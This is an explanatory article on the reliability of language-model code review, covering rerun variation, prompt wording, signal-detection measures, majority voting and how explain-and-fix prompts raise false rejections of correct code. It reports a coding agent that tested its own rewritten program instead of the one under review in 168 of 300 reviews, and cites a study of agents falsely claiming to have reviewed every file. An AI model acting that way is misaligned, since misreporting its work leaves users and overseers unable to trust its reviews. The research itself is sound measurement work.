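# The reliability of language-model review: how the prompt changes the verdict on code and documents

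## What a model does when it reviews code, and how its errors are counted

To have a language model review code, someone gives it the code and a description of what the code should do, and asks whether the code is correct. The model's yes-or-no answer is its verdict. Programmers do this with scripts they have just written. Companies also build it into pipelines where the verdict can hold up a change, partly because models now produce work faster than people can check it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists content moderation and compliance review among the other jobs that one model now does on another's output. Much of the research on verdicts uses short programs, because researchers can usually find out by other means whether they work.

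### A small function and its broken twin

The greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers is the largest number that divides both; for 35 and 21 it is 7. Euclid's method for finding it rests on a fact that the University of Vermont's *Euclid’s Algorithm (GCD)* explains through repeated division: the greatest common divisor of a and b equals that of b and the remainder of a divided by b. The numbers shrink until the second one reaches zero, and then the first one is the answer. In the programming language Python, which writes that remainder as `a % b`, the method takes four lines:

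```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(b, a % b)
```

So `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(21, 14)`, which calls `gcd(14, 7)`, which calls `gcd(7, 0)` and returns 7.

QuixBugs, a collection of 40 small programs with known bugs, includes a greatest-common-divisor function whose last line calls `gcd(a % b, b)` instead of `gcd(b, a % b)`. With this bug, `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`. The remainder of 14 divided by 21 is 14, so that call repeats with the same arguments until Python stops it with an error. The second number never changes, so the function returns only if that number is zero at the start.

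Running the code exposes this fault at once. In *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (2018), the faulty function failed all five of its tests with a stack overflow, the usual result when a function keeps calling itself.

### How a verdict comes about

A model reviewing code cannot run anything unless someone has given it the tools. Its input is a single text containing the instructions, the requirement, the code and anything else in the conversation. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the"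 has 0.33. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Each token therefore depends on both the prompt and the model's output so far.

Suppose, as an invented example, that after a review prompt the token YES has probability 0.8 and NO has 0.2. Ten runs of the same prompt would then reject the same code about twice. Adding a sentence to the prompt might change the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, or hardly change them. The model processes the code together with the rest of the prompt, so the verdict can depend on a comment in the code, an instruction to act as a senior engineer, a remark about who wrote the code or a request for a fix. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before the visible answer, as did five of the twelve reviewers tested on hardware designs in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026). A chance choice early in that reasoning can affect the verdict.

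A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each token. At zero, the software should always choose the most probable token, but Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs can still give different outputs. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's programming interface accepts only a temperature of 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so users can't lower it on those models.

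A test, by contrast, calls the function with 35 and 21 and compares the result with 7, so remarks about the author cannot affect the outcome. However, tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A review can in principle address every input, but nothing guarantees that it describes the code's behavior correctly.

The faulty `gcd` function has been used to test reviewers since soon after ChatGPT appeared. Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT whether the function had a bug, and it replied that the code "appears to be implemented correctly". After they gave it the error message that Python produces for the inputs 4 and 5, ChatGPT traced the endless loop and offered a working function. Reviewers have improved a great deal since. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*,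 reports that Claude Haiku, given only the code, rejected the same function, followed `gcd(35, 21)` to the repeating call and moved the remainder to the correct position.

A model that is allowed to run code does not necessarily test the program it reviews. Farrag gave 300 programs to a coding agent, a model that can execute commands, to review. It ran the program as given in only one review. In 168 others, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, so it tested the correction but not the original.

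### Three ways to ask about the correct version

The examples below use the correct `gcd` and the requirement "return the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers". The prompts and answers are invented to illustrate what can happen.

- *"Does this function meet the requirement? Reply YES or NO."* The model answers YES.
- *"Does this function meet the requirement? Reply YES or NO. If NO, explain the problem and provide corrected code."* The model answers NO. It objects that the function fails when the first number is smaller than the second, and supplies a version that swaps them first. The objection is wrong: `gcd(21, 35)` calls `gcd(35, 21)`, so the function already does the swap.
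- *"This function froze our server last night. Does it meet the requirement?"* The model answers NO and describes an endless recursion, which is the fault of the other version.

The first is a verdict-only prompt and the second an explain-and-fix prompt. Both follow a pattern from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which calls them Direct and Full and whose measurements started much of the current argument about wording. The Full prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so if the model has no hidden reasoning, the request for an explanation can influence the verdict but the explanation itself cannot. The third prompt adds framing, which is information or wording that suggests an answer while the code stays the same.

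### Whose work is it?

In self-review, a model reviews code that it wrote. This can happen in two ways, and the model's input differs between them. A programmer may ask for a `gcd` function and then type "is that correct?" in the same conversation. The model's input then includes the original request, the code and whatever the model wrote about it, perhaps an assurance that the function handles all cases. Alternatively, the programmer may open a new session and paste in only the requirement and the code, which need not indicate that the model wrote the code.

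A fresh session still uses the same model. If its training led it to misread an ambiguous requirement while writing the code, it may well misread the requirement the same way while reviewing. The model also generally assigns the code a fairly high probability, because it generated that code. Chen and colleagues mention self-preference among the known biases of model judges, a tendency to rate their own outputs higher because those outputs are more familiar.

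A reviewer from another model family may miss different errors, though models trained on similar data can miss some of the same ones. The prompt can also misstate who wrote the code, as when a user writes "a colleague sent me this" above the model's own code or "you wrote this" above someone else's. Researchers can use these false labels to separate the effect of a model having written the code from the effect of being told that it did.

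### Two ways to be wrong

Since the code is either correct or faulty and the verdict is either yes or no, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Verdict: correct | Verdict: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **The code is correct** | correct acceptance | **false rejection** |
| **The code is faulty** | **false acceptance** | correct rejection |

A NO on the working `gcd` is a false rejection, and a YES on the looping one is a false acceptance. The false-rejection rate is the share of *correct* programs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of *faulty* programs that it accepts. A reviewer that rejects everything therefore has a false-acceptance rate of 0% and a false-rejection rate of 100%.

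The term "false negative" can mean opposite errors in different papers. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive case, so their false negative is a rejection of correct code, which wastes some of a developer's time. *Improving MPI Error Detection and Repair with Large Language Models* (2026) treats a defect as the positive case, so its false negative is a missed defect, which lets a bug through. The meaning of "false positive" is also reversed between the two papers. Mahmud, like the MPI paper, treats faulty code as the positive case, but avoids the confusion by reporting errors as "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

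A reviewer's measured error rate depends partly on how its verdicts are extracted from free text and on the benchmark's labels, which record whether each program is correct or faulty. Jin and Chen's software takes the first YES or NO anywhere in the response, while Farrag counted it only on a line of its own or after the word "Answer". The two methods disagreed on only 28 of 30,597 answers, so the choice matters little with prompts of this kind. The labels can matter much more, since Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of their labels. Rejecting one of those programs would have been counted as a false rejection, even though the program was faulty.

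A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty hardware modules, but rejected only 41% with a correct explanation of the defect. All these rejections are usually counted as correct, whatever the explanation. The problem was smaller across all twelve models, where 94% of correct rejections named the real defect.

### Threshold and discrimination

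When a new prompt makes a model catch more bugs, the model may have become better at telling faulty code from correct code, or it may be rejecting more code of both kinds. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, measures these two effects separately.

We can think of each program as producing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, which rejects the program when that amount passes a fixed *threshold*. "Suspicion" here means whatever in the model's calculation pushes it towards NO, not a feeling. Faulty programs tend to produce more suspicion than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination* is how far apart the groups are. Lowering the threshold makes the reviewer reject more faulty programs and more correct ones, without changing discrimination.

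Let $H$ be the share of faulty programs that the reviewer rejects and $F$ the share of correct programs that it rejects, which is the false-rejection rate. The false-acceptance rate is then $1 - H$. The function $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution: $z(p)$ is the point on the bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give the standard formulas, with $d'$ (read "d-prime") for discrimination and $c$ for the threshold:

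$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Suppose the reviewer's suspicion is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and with a mean of $-d'/2$ for correct code and $+d'/2$ for faulty code. If the reviewer rejects everything above a threshold $c$, then $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(F) = -d'/2 - c$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $d'$, and adding them gives $-2c$. The threshold is midway between the two means when $c$ is zero, and a negative $c$ means the reviewer rejects readily.

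This invented example uses 100 faulty and 100 correct programs. The second row shows the same reviewer as in the first row, but with "be strict" added to the prompt. The third row shows a different reviewer that is better at telling faulty programs from correct ones.

| | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Right verdicts out of 200 | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 84 | 16 | 168 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
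| Stricter prompt | 93 | 31 | 162 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Better reviewer | 93 | 7 | 186 | 2.95 | 0.00 |

The second and third rows show the same improvement in bugs caught, from 84 to 93, so counting only caught bugs would not distinguish them. In the second row, there are also 15 more false rejections, and $d'$ is unchanged except for rounding. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

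Two models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a benchmark about when to call an outside tool. Their balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to cases that need the tool and cases that don't, were 0.65 and 0.64. Yet one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time.

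Mahmud does not compute $d'$ for code review, but it can be calculated from the counts. Of 114 faulty and 114 correct modules, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 4 faulty ones and rejected 2 correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all the faulty modules and 15 correct ones. A rejection rate of exactly 1 has an infinite $z$, so analysts usually apply a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. With this correction, $d'$ is about 3.8 for Haiku and 3.7 for Gemini, so on these figures they distinguish faulty from correct modules about equally well. Haiku's $c$ is roughly +0.1 and Gemini's is −0.8, which means Gemini rejects more readily. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts, and Gemini's $d'$ would have been noticeably lower if it had accepted a couple of faulty modules.

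Some evidence suggests that prompts mostly affect the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, for 13 models that had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in $c$ and 8% of that in $d'$. Refusing a request is a different task from reviewing code. Chen and colleagues tested a more similar task, in which five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations against stated criteria. Attaching a detailed account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its recommendation raised false rejections from 39% to 60%. $c$ fell from −0.94 to −1.59, and $d'$ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. But the reviewers caught nearly every error in both conditions, so the steadiness of $d'$ depends on a drop in misses from 1.4% to zero and is much less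 certain than the rise in false rejections.

Some changes that alter verdicts affect discrimination as well as the threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that raising the temperature did both in 168,000 trials of factual questions on three models. The measured threshold also includes any preference for one answer word. When Dong and colleagues reversed their question so that NO meant "go ahead", the apparent caution of four of the 16 models they tested turned out to be mainly a preference for the word "No". They also caution that a $c$ calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark. Values of $c$ can therefore be compared fairly for one reviewer on the same programs, but generally not across benchmarks.

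## The same work judged twice: variation between runs and between wordings

Suppose a model accepts a function and then rejects it when the user rewords the request. The new wording may have caused this flip (a change of verdict on unchanged work), but the verdict might also have flipped if the user had sent the first prompt again. To tell the two apart, we need the *rerun baseline*, which is how often verdicts flip when a model receives exactly the same prompt in a new conversation. Replying "are you sure?" to the first answer doesn't count as a rerun, because the reply changes the model's input.

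### Counting the extra flips

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer rejects a certain program with probability 0.2 on each run. The probability that one of two independent runs rejects it and the other accepts it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. So almost a third of reruns reverse the verdict, even though the reviewer accepts the program four times out of five.

The added sentence in that example raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4. The rerun baseline for the new prompt is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. One run of each prompt gives different verdicts with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, so someone who ran each prompt once on many such programs would see about 44% of the verdicts change. The added sentence accounts for only four percentage points of that, because the two rerun baselines average 40%. Without the baselines, they might attribute the whole 44% to the sentence.

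For rejection probabilities $p$ and $q$ under the two prompts, the extra flips are

$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{flips between prompts}}-\underbrace{\left[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{average rerun baseline}}=(p-q)^2$$

Because the difference is squared, a moderate change in probability produces very few extra flips. In the example, the sentence doubled the chance of rejection, which would also double the false rejections if the programs were correct, yet it produced only four extra flips per hundred programs. Comparing the rejection rates directly would show this change much more clearly. But a new wording might make a reviewer stricter about some programs and more lenient about others, so that the overall rejection rate hardly moves and only the extra flips show the change. It's therefore worth measuring both rejection rates and flips.

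### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to zero usually lowers the rerun baseline but doesn't eliminate it.

One likely reason is rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic on fractions, so the order of additions can change the total. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Companies that serve language models process many users' requests in batches, and the contents of a batch can affect the order of the calculations. Some models also send each token through only a few of their internal parts, called experts, and other requests in the batch can influence which ones. The resulting differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the software picks and therefore the rest of the answer.

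Ayyagari (2026) names these as probable causes in *Pinned and Still Unstable* but does not test them. The study measured the effect by having four models compare the same chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Most comparisons were stable, but a minority were close to a coin toss. In one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped on 4.9% of comparisons overall, but the rate was about 40% on the items where it ever changed its verdict.

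Judges seem somewhat less consistent between runs on harder questions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reran 16 judges at temperature zero. The average consistency score, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, was 0.943 on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences between chatbot answers. It was 0.911 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers and include mathematics and coding.

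### What rewording adds

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) compared the effect of rewording with a rerun baseline for 25 models and 880 items. Each item came with two instructions that called for the same decision in different words. For example, one pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both to be answered YES or NO. The researchers also repeated the prompts unchanged, then subtracted each model's agreement across these repeats from its agreement across wordings.

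Claude Haiku gave the same verdict on every factual statement when it got the same prompt twice, and on 95.6% of them after rewording. Rewording therefore changed 4.4 more verdicts per hundred than repeating the prompt did. This difference was 1.6 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 14 for Magistral Small, and it averaged 5.7 over the 24 models whose verdicts were repeatable enough to interpret.

Of the four tasks, this one is closest to code review, because the model gives a yes-or-no verdict on a single item. Most of the models repeated nearly all their factual verdicts, so their extra flips must come mainly from statements that consistently get YES under one wording and NO under the other. Rerunning either prompt would not reveal these flips. A programmer who gets the same verdict five times from one prompt has therefore learned little about what a reworded prompt would produce.

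Results varied more across the other tasks. Rating a summary's coherence from one to five produced 18.1 extra flips per hundred, though this fell to 7.4 when the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers produced 4.5, and choosing the more relevant of two passages produced 3.4. The researchers had set two extra flips per hundred as the smallest effect of practical interest. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the factuality and coherence tasks clearly exceeded it.

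A noisy reviewer can seem less sensitive to wording than it is. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Its extra flips from rewording also fell, from 20.6 to 12.4 per hundred, because there was less agreement left to lose. For this reason, the researchers don't interpret results where a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and hid the temperature setting, and it is unclear which caused the noise. Code reviewers often run inside such software, so a baseline from direct calls to the model may overstate their consistency.

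A reworded prompt also has to ask for the same thing as the original. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its factuality prompts reversed the meaning of the answers, so models that answered both prompts correctly were counted as inconsistent.

### A steady total over unsteady verdicts

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two other models' answers to 500 prompts, 253 about coding and 247 about mathematics. Yorke fixed the model version and set the temperature to zero. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss.

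Three unchanged runs gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, which make the judge look more consistent than it was. On average, 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between any two runs. Between the first two, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the total score.

The same cancellation can happen in code review. Two runs over a thousand programs might both reject 8% but disagree about which ones. The disagreement matters a great deal to a developer whose change is waiting for review, though not much to someone choosing between reviewers.

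Yorke also varied the instructions and subtracted the average of the two rerun baselines:

| Change to GPT-4.1's instructions | Outcomes changed | Extra flips (percentage points) | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a description of the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 3.8 | +0.5 |
| Putting accuracy first | 26.9% | 6.7 | −0.5 |
| Asking only for the verdict | 41.6% | 28.2 | −4.1 |

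The coding description was wrong for the mathematics prompts. On the coding prompts alone, it added 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Without a baseline, the description would have appeared to change almost a quarter of the verdicts.

The last row combines several changes, because the verdict-only setup also dropped instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. With this setup, GPT-4.1 called far more ties and its verdicts were much more repeatable, with a rerun baseline of 5.6%. This may be because a model writing out its reasoning produces many more tokens in which two runs can diverge. Greater repeatability doesn't make the shorter answers more accurate, and Yorke had no correct verdicts to check them against.

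The 21.2% figure is probably too high an estimate of how often a yes-or-no reviewer would change its verdict between runs. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of outcomes went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Yorke also chose two models with nearly equal scores, which makes close calls common. The outcome changed on 43.4% of reruns when GPT-4.1 had called a tie, but on only about 5% when it had a strong preference.

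### From coin flips to near-perfect agreement

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, with 50 trials per question at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of trials went against the majority verdict for their question. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but both models exceeded 20% on eight of the questions. At temperature zero, the two models' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

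These trials were not exact reruns because Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers, so the figure includes any preference for whichever answer came first. Yagubyan also found that a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 trials, so on a nearly tied question the majority can change by chance. Yagubyan doesn't report how often it changed between two sets of trials with the *same* prompt, so we can't tell how many of the five changes the wording caused.

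Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found a much more consistent judge. They had AI agents review collections of files, then examined the 774 reviews in which the agent had not opened every file. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each report eight times, deciding whether it admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and 2.3% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with Yagubyan's 13.6%.

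Much of the difference probably comes from what each model was asked to do. Opus 4.8 received definitions of the categories and a list of the files that the agent had and hadn't opened, so it only had to compare the report with the list. GPT-4o-mini had to decide which of two good answers was better, and sometimes neither may have been. Even Opus's verdicts varied when a case lay near the boundary between categories. Of the 69 reports without a unanimous verdict, 43 involved the line between claiming to have read everything and merely failing to mention the unopened files. Opus 4.8 is also a newer and stronger model, and it used a high reasoning setting. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

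Part of the range comes from differences in what the studies count. Yorke counts disagreements between two runs, while Yagubyan, like Smyth and colleagues, counts departures from the majority. Two runs can disagree up to about twice as often as one run departs from the majority, so Yagubyan's 13.6% could correspond to as much as 27% on Yorke's measure.

### How much of this applies to code

Most of these verdicts are not about code. The models in JudgeSense judged statements, summaries, passages and chat answers, and Ayyagari's compared chat answers. Opus 4.8 judged reports about file reviews. Only three of Yagubyan's 29 questions were about coding, and they were among the less stable ones, with flip rates of 39% and 22% for the two models. Yorke has the most evidence on coding. The rerun baseline on its coding prompts, calculated from the published figures, is about 18.5%, close to the figure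 for the full set. But GPT-4.1 was choosing the better of two answers, not deciding whether a program met its requirement.

The exact rates therefore shouldn't be applied to code review. A competent reviewer should accept a working `gcd` function almost every time, because it isn't being compared with a near equal. But flips probably concentrate on close calls in code review too. Those would include ambiguous requirements, unusual inputs that the requirement doesn't mention, and defects that the model only sometimes notices.

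*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a study of security review, provides more direct evidence. It reports ten runs for each of 26 prompts with four Claude models. On average, 80.7% of the runs gave the most common verdict. The averages ranged from 70.4% for Haiku 4.5 in one setup to 85.8% for Sonnet 4.6 in the other, and no model was fully consistent on more than 11 prompts. If the pipeline generated new code in each run, some of this variation comes from differences in the code rather than from the reviewer.

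*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells security scanners, compared models' findings with those of the company's own scanner over five identical runs. Of the 158 known flaws that the models found, 134 appeared in all five runs. The models also reported 161 problems that the scanner had not, and only 22 of those appeared in all five runs, while half appeared in just one.

Combined, these counts show that 86% of the 156 findings that appeared in all five runs matched the scanner, compared with 15% of the 163 that appeared less often. The scanner can miss real flaws, so an unmatched finding isn't necessarily wrong. Even so, a programmer who gets an alarming objection from a model could reasonably rerun the review in a new session to see whether the objection comes back.

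Broader reviews can be less repeatable even when the findings are real. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested models on proposed changes to real software projects, and only 27 of the defects that one model correctly identified appeared in all five of its runs.

Claims about wording in code review need the same baseline. If Farrag or Jin and Chen find that asking for a fix changes some verdicts, the number of changes means little until we know how many verdicts would change if the same prompt were run again. This matters less for a difference in the overall false-rejection rate, because random flips in both directions tend to cancel out over many programs.

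### What a vote can fix

If verdicts vary at random, taking the majority verdict from several runs helps only when the model tends towards the correct verdict for that particular program.

Let $p$ be the probability that one run rejects the program, and suppose the runs are independent. A majority of three rejects if all three runs reject, with probability $p^3$, or if exactly two do, with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. For any odd number of runs $n$, the probability is

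$$P(\text{majority rejects})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that one run rejects | Majority of 3 rejects | Majority of 11 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.97% |

Voting reduces random errors but reinforces errors the model makes in most runs. If the program in the 30% row is correct, voting over eleven runs cuts the chance of a false rejection from 30% to about 8%. The program in the 70% row may also be correct, but the model usually misreads it, so voting makes a false rejection more likely.

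The same table applies to faulty programs. If a single run catches a subtle bug 30% of the time, a majority of three runs will reject the program only 21.6% of the time. Rejecting the program if *any* of the three runs rejects it would catch the bug 65.7% of the time, but this lowers the threshold for rejection rather than removing noise. For correct programs that a single run rejects 10% of the time, the same rule would raise the rejection rate to 27.1%.

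A false-rejection rate alone doesn't show whether taking a majority vote over repeated runs will help. Suppose a reviewer rejects 30% of correct programs. It might reject each correct program with probability 0.3, in which case 42% of verdicts would flip on a rerun and a majority of three would reduce the rate to 21.6%. Or it might reject the same 30% on every run and accept the rest, in which case no verdicts would flip and the rate would stay at 30% with voting.

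Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. In an invented example, 80 of 100 correct programs each have a 10% chance of being rejected, and the other 20 each have a 70% chance. On average, one run wrongly rejects 22 programs, a majority vote of three runs rejects 17.9, and a majority vote of eleven rejects 18.5. With more votes the number rises towards 20, because the majority eventually rejects every program in the second group. Most of the reduction comes from the first two extra runs.

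In Yagubyan's results, the noise was similarly uneven, concentrated in a few nearly tied questions. A single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority of three trials matched it about 90% of the time, compared with the roughly 95% expected if every question had been equally noisy, and reaching 95% took eleven trials. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 trials were not enough to reach 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the model's own long-run verdict, which may be wrong.

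A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman and colleagues measured a repeat reliability of 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B, the highest of their 16 judges, but the answer in the model's favored position won about 69% of the time. In *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a distracting note in the prompt cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77% to 63%. Repeating that prompt and taking a vote would leave the note in every run.

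Temperature zero has a similar limitation. When a model answers with a single word and no reasoning, choosing the most probable word gives the same result as a vote over infinitely many runs. A reviewer with a 60% chance of rejecting a correct program would then reject it every time, apart from rounding effects.

Votes from different models can help with biases that the models don't share, but the models' errors still overlap. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families together provided only about two votes' worth of independent information because their errors overlapped so much.

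## Asking for an explanation and a fix

A programmer who hears that a function is wrong usually wants to know why, and may want a corrected version too, so it is convenient to ask for the verdict, explanation and fix in one prompt. Jin and Chen found that models rejected many more correct programs under such a prompt, although having to justify a verdict might be expected to make a model judge more carefully. Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models and found a smaller increase. Farrag also showed that many of the supposedly correct programs were faulty, so some of the rejections counted as errors in both studies may have been right.

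### From correct programs to matched pairs

In the first version of the experiment, reported in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models only correct programs, along with the written requirements. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the programs when asked only for a verdict and 89.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Across three benchmarks, adding these requests raised the average false-rejection rate from 40.5% to 76.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 28.4% to 34.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.0% to 37.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

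In their 2026 study, Jin and Chen paired each correct program with a faulty one written for the same requirement, so that a model could not score perfectly by answering YES every time. They used 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of simple exercises) and 40 from QuixBugs. Five models reviewed both versions at temperature zero.

All three prompts gave the model the requirement and the code, and told it to act as a senior software engineer. The verdict-only prompt asked for a yes or no on whether the code met the requirement. A middle prompt asked for the same verdict followed by a short explanation, whichever the verdict was. The explain-and-fix prompt first asked for a YES or NO, and told the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. If the answer was NO, the model had to explain the problem with reference to particular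 lines or behaviors, and then correct the code.

### More rejections of both kinds of program

Farrag averaged Jin and Chen's results, giving each model and each benchmark equal weight. False rejections rose from 41.9% with the verdict-only prompt to 60.7% with the explain-and-fix prompt, while false acceptances fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The averages for the individual models, calculated in the same way, vary widely:

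| Model | False rejection, verdict-only | False rejection, explain-and-fix | False acceptance, verdict-only | False acceptance, explain-and-fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 73.7% | 5.7% | under 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 35.4% | 13.8% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.6% | 49.4% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 83.3% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 45.6% | 61.9% | 17.3% | 12.2% |

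False rejections rose for every model on every benchmark, by 3.8 to 52.0 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest average increase and the largest single increase, which was on MBPP. Without GPT-4o, the average increase would be 13.2 points instead of 18.8.

On HumanEval, GPT-4o with the verdict-only prompt accepted 4 of the 164 faulty programs and rejected 43 of the 164 correct ones. With the explain-and-fix prompt, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected 120 correct ones, 77 more than with the verdict-only prompt.

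In signal detection terms, the second prompt mostly lowered GPT-4o's threshold for calling a program faulty. Jin and Chen don't calculate $d'$ or $c$, but with the log-linear correction their counts give a $c$ of about −0.65 for the first prompt and −1.68 for the second. $d'$ falls from about 2.6 to 2.1, though this fall is less certain than the change in threshold because GPT-4o missed no bugs with the second prompt. Still, these figures give no evidence that GPT-4o became better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

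The middle prompt produced an average false-rejection rate of 51.0%, about halfway between the other two. On average, asking for an explanation and asking for a fix each added about nine points, but few of the individual models fit that pattern. Llama rejected more correct programs with the middle prompt than with the explain-and-fix prompt. On HumanEval, asking Mistral for an explanation lowered its false rejections from 35.9% to 31.1% and raised its false acceptances from 6.7% to 14.6%. When the prompt also asked for a fix, its false rejections rose to 48.8%.

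Some of this unevenness may be noise. Jin and Chen did not measure how much results vary when the same prompt is rerun, but their paper contains two sets of results for the explain-and-fix prompt, the second of which they used as the starting point for testing a filter. Gemini's average false-rejection rate is 35.4% in the first set and 25.0% in the second. Its rate for the verdict-only prompt, 28.4%, falls between the two, so it's unclear whether asking for a fix made Gemini stricter. The average across all five models differs less, at 60.7% and 58.3%, and the overall increase appears with either set.

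The differences between the 2025 and 2026 papers are larger. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o's false-rejection rate on HumanEval was 47.6% in the first and 26.2% in the second. An update to the model or a small change in the set-up could explain the gap. Either way, the rates are a poor guide to how often GPT-4o would reject correct code in someone else's pipeline.

### The reasons given for rejecting correct code

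Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by the main objection in each. Four categories covered 87.2% of them. The invented examples below apply each objection to the working `gcd` function.

| Objection | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error: the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% | "The recursion does not correctly reduce both numbers." |
| Added requirement: the code breaks a rule that nobody stated | 14.1% | "The function does not reject negative numbers." |
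| Boundary error: the code goes wrong at the edge of a range | 13.2% | "The recursion should stop when `b` is 1." |
| Misread specification: the requirement means something else | 11.7% | "The function should return the smallest common multiple." |

The models mostly claimed that the code would give wrong results. They rarely complained about speed, style or numerical precision, so they were mostly not holding the code to high standards of workmanship. In the largest category, they often gave no specific input on which the code would fail. Some explanations contradicted the verdict they accompanied.

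All five models cited logic errors more often than any other objection. Llama added requirements particularly often, while GPT-4o raised boundary objections comparatively often. Boundary mistakes are common in real programs, and Jin and Chen suggest that the models may treat how common they are as evidence against the specific program they are reviewing.

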